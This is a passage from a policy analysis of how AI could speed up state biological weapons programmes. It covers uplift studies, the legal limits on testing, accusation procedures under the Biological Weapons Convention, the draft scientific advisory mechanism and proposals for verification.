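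The cases also differ in what the actor wants. The amateur and the terrorists want a traditional agent, meaning an existing one with known potential as a weapon. The student and one of the states try to enhance an agent, and another state tries to create a novel one. Of the other two states, one pursues a toxin and the other pursues the modification of human performance, which is not obviously a biological weapon. No state in the set wants a traditional agent, although the Soviet Union based its anthrax and smallpox weapons on known diseases. A reader therefore can't compare what AI does for a state with what it does for a terrorist group attempting the same thing.

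The MITRE report covers the creation of agents but not their delivery, where a state's engineers and testing grounds would matter most. LaLonde and colleagues concluded that AI shortens timelines and lowers barriers but is very unlikely to give an unskilled person dramatic capabilities. They wrote in early 2024, when they considered chatbots no better than a web search for some research purposes, and recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

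Bajema and Zarka examined every stage from research to delivery for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Over a year they reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, surveyed them about each stage and held an expert workshop on the next five to ten years. They concluded that the change AI is bringing has so far been gradual rather than revolutionary. For biological weapons, they expected AI to improve efficiency without removing existing hurdles. Their approach is better suited to assessing states than MITRE's because it includes the later stages and separates what an actor can do from what it wants.

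Both reports contain opinions, however well informed. Bajema and Zarka favoured experts who advise or support government decision-makers, because much of the published literature is speculative. These experts may know things that others don't, but they may also share assumptions. Experts can be confidently wrong about AI. The panel that forecast Active Site's results made this mistake, but its error was visible because it gave numbers. In future surveys, experts could estimate how many months AI would save at each stage and predict the results of a team trial before it ended. Assessors could then give more weight to the experts whose predictions were accurate.

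The two approaches would also work better together. A table with a row for each actor and a column for each stage, covering the same kind of weapon throughout, would show where experts think a state gains more than a small group and where there is no evidence.

### The limit on realistic tests

The most convincing proof that AI helps a state build a biological weapon would be a team building one with AI. Article I forbids this, and according to the press article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, developing just the components for such a demonstration would probably violate the Convention too.

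A government might reply that measuring a threat is defensive research. That argument is stronger for agents than for equipment, because the Convention's exception for protective purposes does not cover equipment or means of delivery designed for hostile use. The government could argue that it had designed a test component only for measurement, but other states would have to take its word for that. American officials faced this problem in the late 1990s, when the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomblet with no agent in it, and they disagreed about whether the Convention allowed it.

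Private researchers have met the same limit. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that the screening software of companies that sell made-to-order DNA could not reliably detect the results. The team then helped improve the software, but never made the proteins, so it could not show that they would work. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports, without saying who gave the warning, that the researchers had been warned that making the proteins might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons". Article I binds governments, so a company would more directly risk breaking the national laws that implement the Convention, but the work could also embarrass the government that allowed it.

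In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, calls laboratory testing an important reality check but says international treaties might prohibit it. This legal uncertainty discourages research, since few laboratories would want to be the test case.

Assessors can partly avoid this problem by testing with harmless substitutes. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used safe proteins as stand-ins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Experiments like theirs are needed because the severity of the risk from redesigned proteins is unclear without them. Their method suits the research stage, and the enzyme trial sketched above would apply the same principle to development and production. Substitutes are much less suitable for delivery,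 because a test realistic enough to be informative could amount to designing part of a weapon. Assessors may have to rely on history and expert judgement for that stage.

The ethical limit is stricter than the legal one. A successful demonstration of uplift with dangerous material would leave behind a trained team and a written record of how they did it. Even computational results can be hazardous to publish. The Microsoft team and the journal *Science* withheld some data and software and asked a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to decide who has a legitimate need for them. State-focused assessments will probably need similar arrangements, which would make it harder for sceptical governments to check the findings.

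### How the evidence fits the outcomes

The table sets each kind of evidence against the five outcomes.

| Evidence | Programme time | Staff and specialists | Cost | Chance of failure | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past programmes | Baseline without AI | Patchy baseline | Patchy baseline | Rough baseline from few cases | Biased towards programmes that came to light |
| Team trials | Direct, for the stages tested | Direct, for hours worked and outside help | Direct, for a civilian project | Direct, for the stages tested | Limited to purchases and enquiries |
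| Pathway analysis | Combines estimates for each step | Lists needs at each step | Adds up estimates | Shows alternative routes | Lists signs and gaps in monitoring |
| Tool ratings | Indirect | Skill needed to use each tool | Little | Little | None |
| National capacity | Whether a gain is feasible for that state | People and skills available | What the state already owns | Indirect | Little |
| Studies of intent and outward signs | None | None | None | None | Direct, for invented cases |
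| Expert judgement | Estimates for untested stages | Estimates | Estimates | Estimates, often uncertain | Estimates |

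## Who could collect and judge that evidence under the Convention

Researchers who test novices can publish their methods and results, and scientists in any country can check them. Much of the evidence about state programmes comes from intelligence agencies, which often can't explain how they know something without exposing their sources. Presenting this evidence can also amount to accusing a government of breaking Article I.

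Suppose one government tells the other parties to the Convention that a rival is using AI and will have a biological weapon in three years instead of six. The parties would need to find out whether the rival has a programme at all, and the answer may depend on a single informant. They would also need to find out whether AI could halve the length of such a programme, a general question that scientists could study without knowing which government was accused. The Convention has procedures for accusations, though they have worked badly, and its parties are negotiating an advisory mechanism that could take up the general question about AI.

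### Accusations against a named state

Article V commits parties to consult one another about problems in applying the Convention. They can do this privately or request a formal meeting of all parties. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council and should supply all possible evidence. If the Council starts an investigation, parties must cooperate with it.

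Russia used both articles in 2022, alleging weapons work at American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. According to CBW Events, the formal meeting that September ended without consensus on its outcome, and the Security Council then rejected Russia's draft resolution. Experts familiar with peaceful biological research saw nothing in the published material inconsistent with such research. But the Council had only declined to act on the complaint, so the parties still had no shared finding on whether the laboratories complied.

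Governments can also publish their own findings. The US State Department regularly reports on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. In recent editions, it concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and raises concerns about activities in Iran and China. All four governments reject the accusations. The public reports include little of the intelligence behind these conclusions, so a delegate from a third country has to decide how far to trust the US government.

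A shared finding is much harder to reach. The accused government takes part in an Article V meeting and can block consensus there. A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia and China are permanent members, so either could veto a resolution against itself, Iran or North Korea.

A national finding is quicker and can draw on secret evidence, but it may persuade only the accuser's allies, and it can be wrong, as the 2002 claims about Iraq were. It also differs from an uplift study, because proof that a state has a weapons programme would not show that AI had sped it up. If a government claimed both, it could present its estimate of AI's effect separately, so that foreign scientists could check the estimate without seeing any intelligence.

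### The advisory mechanism as drafted

The International Science Council (2025) recommends a dedicated body to systematically assess science relevant to the Convention. The parties decided in 2022 to develop one, and the BWC Working Group set out a detailed design in its draft report of October 2025. Negotiators have since changed some details but kept the basic structure.

| Body | Members in the October 2025 draft | Work |
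|---|---|---|
| Review group | One expert from each party that nominates one | A broad annual review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting committee | Up to 25 experts, whom the review conference chooses from the parties' nominees | Findings and recommendations on the same topics |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts each, including outsiders | One narrow technical question, for a limited time |

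Experts would serve in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments. The 25 members of the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons serve on the same terms, according to UNIDIR. The mechanism would have no power to decide policy.

Negotiators disagreed until August 2026 about how often the review group should report. According to an automated United Nations transcript of the debate on 18 August, Britain objected that holding five annual reports for a review conference would seriously undermine the advice. Russia replied that Article XII gives the review of science to that conference. The next day negotiators agreed that the group would report to the parties every year and that the conference would receive a five-year compilation. Annual reports are much more useful for AI than five-yearly ones, because trial results can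 be out of date within months.

In the text before negotiators that week, the review group could discuss only topics that the review conference assigned or the parties approved. The October 2025 draft allows the mechanism to propose specific topics itself. It also lets the chair propose a temporary working group, which would go ahead if no party objected by a deadline and enough money was available. A single government could therefore stop a study that it thought was aimed at it.

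Temporary groups would still be the most natural place for questions about AI, because they could include people from AI companies and research institutes. All members would have to be citizens of states parties to the Convention, so an Israeli specialist, for example, could not join. But the October draft would let the chair of a temporary group invite additional experts to contribute.

### What negotiators had not settled

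By the second day of the August session, 90.6% of the Working Group's draft report had formal agreement, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). About half had it at the end of the December 2025 session. The agreement is provisional, because no party has to honour its consent to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails.

The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had set aside the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the parties' annual meeting. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes an inconclusive discussion a year earlier about what consensus would mean in the mechanism's reports. Under the October 2025 draft, experts would adopt reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views".

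Suppose 24 members of the reporting committee think that AI could shorten the production stage of a weapons programme, and one disagrees. If consensus means that everyone must accept each finding, the report will not mention the possibility. If it means that everyone accepts the report as a fair account of the discussion, both opinions can appear with the reasons for them. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August, drawing on experience of other advisory bodies, said that recording dissent openly was often more useful. That seems right for AI and state programmes, because experts disagree even about how much tacit knowledge matters, and a report confined to unanimous findings would contain very little.

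Negotiators also disagreed about how to protect the experts' independence. The draft asked each member of the reporting committee and the temporary groups to declare conflicts of interest. Russia saw no need for this because the nominating government would vouch for its expert. It also feared that groundless accusations could be used to obstruct the work. France replied that the discussions could become political without independent experts. India suggested making declarations voluntary, which Panama thought would weaken the mechanism. Meyer kept asking what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether the expert or the government would be to blame.

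Declarations of interest would be especially useful in a study of AI. Many people who understand the most capable models work for companies that sell them, and people who know about state programmes often work for defence ministries. The October draft allows members from industry and from military organisations. As the United States argued in the August debate, an expert with a conflict of interest may still be worth having if everyone knows about the conflict.

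UNODA lists the Working Group's final session for 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting of the parties follows on 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would decide whether to create the mechanism. If that conference takes place late in the year and the October draft's timetable does not change, the review group would first meet in early 2028 and the parties would probably get their first annual report in December 2028.

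The Working Group also decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Money may be another obstacle. CBW Events estimated that the first phase of reforms, of which the mechanism is only one part, would cost two to three times the Convention's current budget. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 review conference, expected agreement in December but warned that without it the whole process "risks imploding".

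CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) mentions that some delegates were already wondering about using another forum if the talks failed. The obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Since it covers only the use of weapons, scientists advising its members could help investigate an alleged attack but would have less reason to study how AI affects a programme's development or production work.

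### Verification and the American AI proposal

The draft report separates scientific advice from judgements about compliance. It would create another working group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures. Under the October 2025 version, this group would have to consider mandatory declarations, on-site and remote checks, and ways to investigate allegations. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, so the parties are unlikely to agree on a way to verify compliance before then.

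*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), published by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, similarly separates verification from scientific review. It treats them as two of the three pillars the treaty needs, and the third is a proper institution.

Zakaria and Naik (2025) would link the two more closely. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, they propose that a designated body give each state a compliance rating, based on the state's annual reports and its reports to the World Health Organization and under Resolution 1540. The advisory mechanism would help keep the list of threats up to date. A state could appeal against its rating, which would give an accused government a hearing without going to the Security Council. But one of the suggested ratings, "purposeful non-compliance", is an accusation.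 If the mechanism's scientists helped decide which states deserved it, governments would have a strong reason to nominate people who would defend them. The scientists could more safely advise on which signs to look for and leave another body to apply them to particular states.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave few details. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that such a system might recognise engineered organisms in environmental samples, identify unusual patterns in research and purchasing, and help to distinguish natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. They also warn that these methods show adversaries how others detect violations.

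A year after the proposal, CBW Events' daily reports from the August 2026 negotiating session mention no American text on an AI system. They record that the United States raised questions about references to "legally-binding" verification measures. Work on a system may be continuing elsewhere, but the parties would have to agree on any such system before it could produce shared findings.

Even a very good AI system could not oblige a government to supply accurate declarations or admit inspectors, although it could sort through declarations, satellite images and trade records faster than a human team. The parties would also have to trust the system. Russia or China would probably treat an alert from a US-run system as another American accusation. A system that every party could inspect would be easier to trust, but a government hiding a weapons programme could test its cover story on it and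 revise the story until the alerts stopped.

### Asking a general question

The parties could instead ask the mechanism how AI changes programmes of a given type, for example how much current AI tools could shorten a secret programme with 200 staff and ordinary commercial equipment. The parties would not have to name anyone, and scientists could work on the question with civilian trials, published histories and pathway analysis. The question also seems to fall within the mechanism's remit, which in the October 2025 draft includes advice on developments that pose a significant risk of use contrary to the Convention.

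Smaller countries would gain most from an agreed estimate of how much time AI would save a state programme. Large powers have intelligence agencies to assess a warning about a rival's programme. CBW Events notes that a number of delegations have just one person available most of the time, and their governments are unlikely to have their own specialists in AI and biological weapons. With the estimate, their delegates could at least ask why an accuser thinks AI will save three years when the scientists expect it to save six months to a year. The estimate would also help governments decide how quickly they need to be able to respond to a violation.

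One objection is that the answer might help a government that wants these weapons. Its planners could use a finding that AI saves a month in research but two years in production to decide where to use AI, just as other states could use it to decide where to look. Keeping the sensitive part confidential, the usual solution, would hardly work here because every party may nominate an expert to the review group, including any party with a secret programme. Those running the mechanism would have to assume that anything it wrote could reach the people they were worried about.

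A government might also take the answer as an accusation. Dozens of states could assemble 200 staff and buy commercial equipment, but very few build their own leading AI models and also have a large biotechnology industry, so a question about such a state would be taken to mean China or the United States. Developing countries might worry that exporters would cite a finding of large uplift to deny them AI tools for medicine. Disputes over export restrictions were among the hardest in the August talks.

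These objections justify limiting the question but not avoiding it. Without a shared answer, governments will rely on national claims that nobody else can check, or on results from novices that do not apply to state programmes. The parties could describe the programme in terms that fit many countries, and ask for a range for the total time saved and how good the evidence is. They could leave out the stage-by-stage estimates that would be most useful to a weapons planner. This would also make the answer less useful for monitoring, so governments would have to make the more detailed estimates themselves.

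The mechanism would probably report at first that nobody knows, because no one has published a controlled trial with teams of scientists. That report would still be worthwhile if it led governments to pay for such a trial.

### Who could collect what

The mechanism could judge evidence, but most of that evidence would have to come from governments and independent institutes. Under the draft, the review group would meet for four days a year and the reporting committee for six. The October 2025 version adds three staff to support them but provides no money for experiments.

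| Evidence | Governments | Advisory mechanism | Independent institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with scientists or teams | Can pay for them | Can compare published results | Best placed to run and publish them |
| Histories of past programmes | Hold the closed archives | Can ask parties to release records | Can build a common dataset |
| Pathway analysis | Can add secret information about a particular state | Can review versions that name no state | Can develop and test the method |
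| Ratings of AI tools | Can seek access to unreleased models | Can compare rating methods | Can rate public tools regularly |
| National capacity | Know their own, and spy on others' | Can describe types of state | Can use public data |
| Intent and outward signs | Main source on real cases | Can advise on which signs are informative | Can run exercises with fictional cases |

The best arrangement for trials is probably for governments to fund them, institutes to run them and the mechanism to review the results. An institute can publish its methods and let critics examine the data. But a group funded by the US defence department, for instance, may not convince a government that distrusts the United States, however careful its work. A review by scientists from many regions, including some nominated by sceptical governments, could make the results more widely credible. If the mechanism also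 commented on a trial's design before the trial began, reviewers who had approved the method would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result.

Old programmes are a promising subject for cooperation because a government that closed its programme decades ago can release its records, with technical details removed, without admitting to a current violation. States that have never admitted to a past programme are unlikely to take part, so the dataset would remain incomplete.

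AI companies hold some evidence that neither governments nor institutes can easily obtain, such as tests of unreleased models and records of how people use released ones. In the October 2025 draft, only states parties nominate members of the two standing bodies, so a company would need its government's support or an invitation to a temporary working group to take part. A company might be willing to share summaries of its tests with trained scientists. Customer records would be harder to share, because a pattern of suspicious questions from one country would be evidence about a named state. The company's own government could investigate the pattern and raise it under Article V if necessary, but the company should not send it to an international scientific panel.
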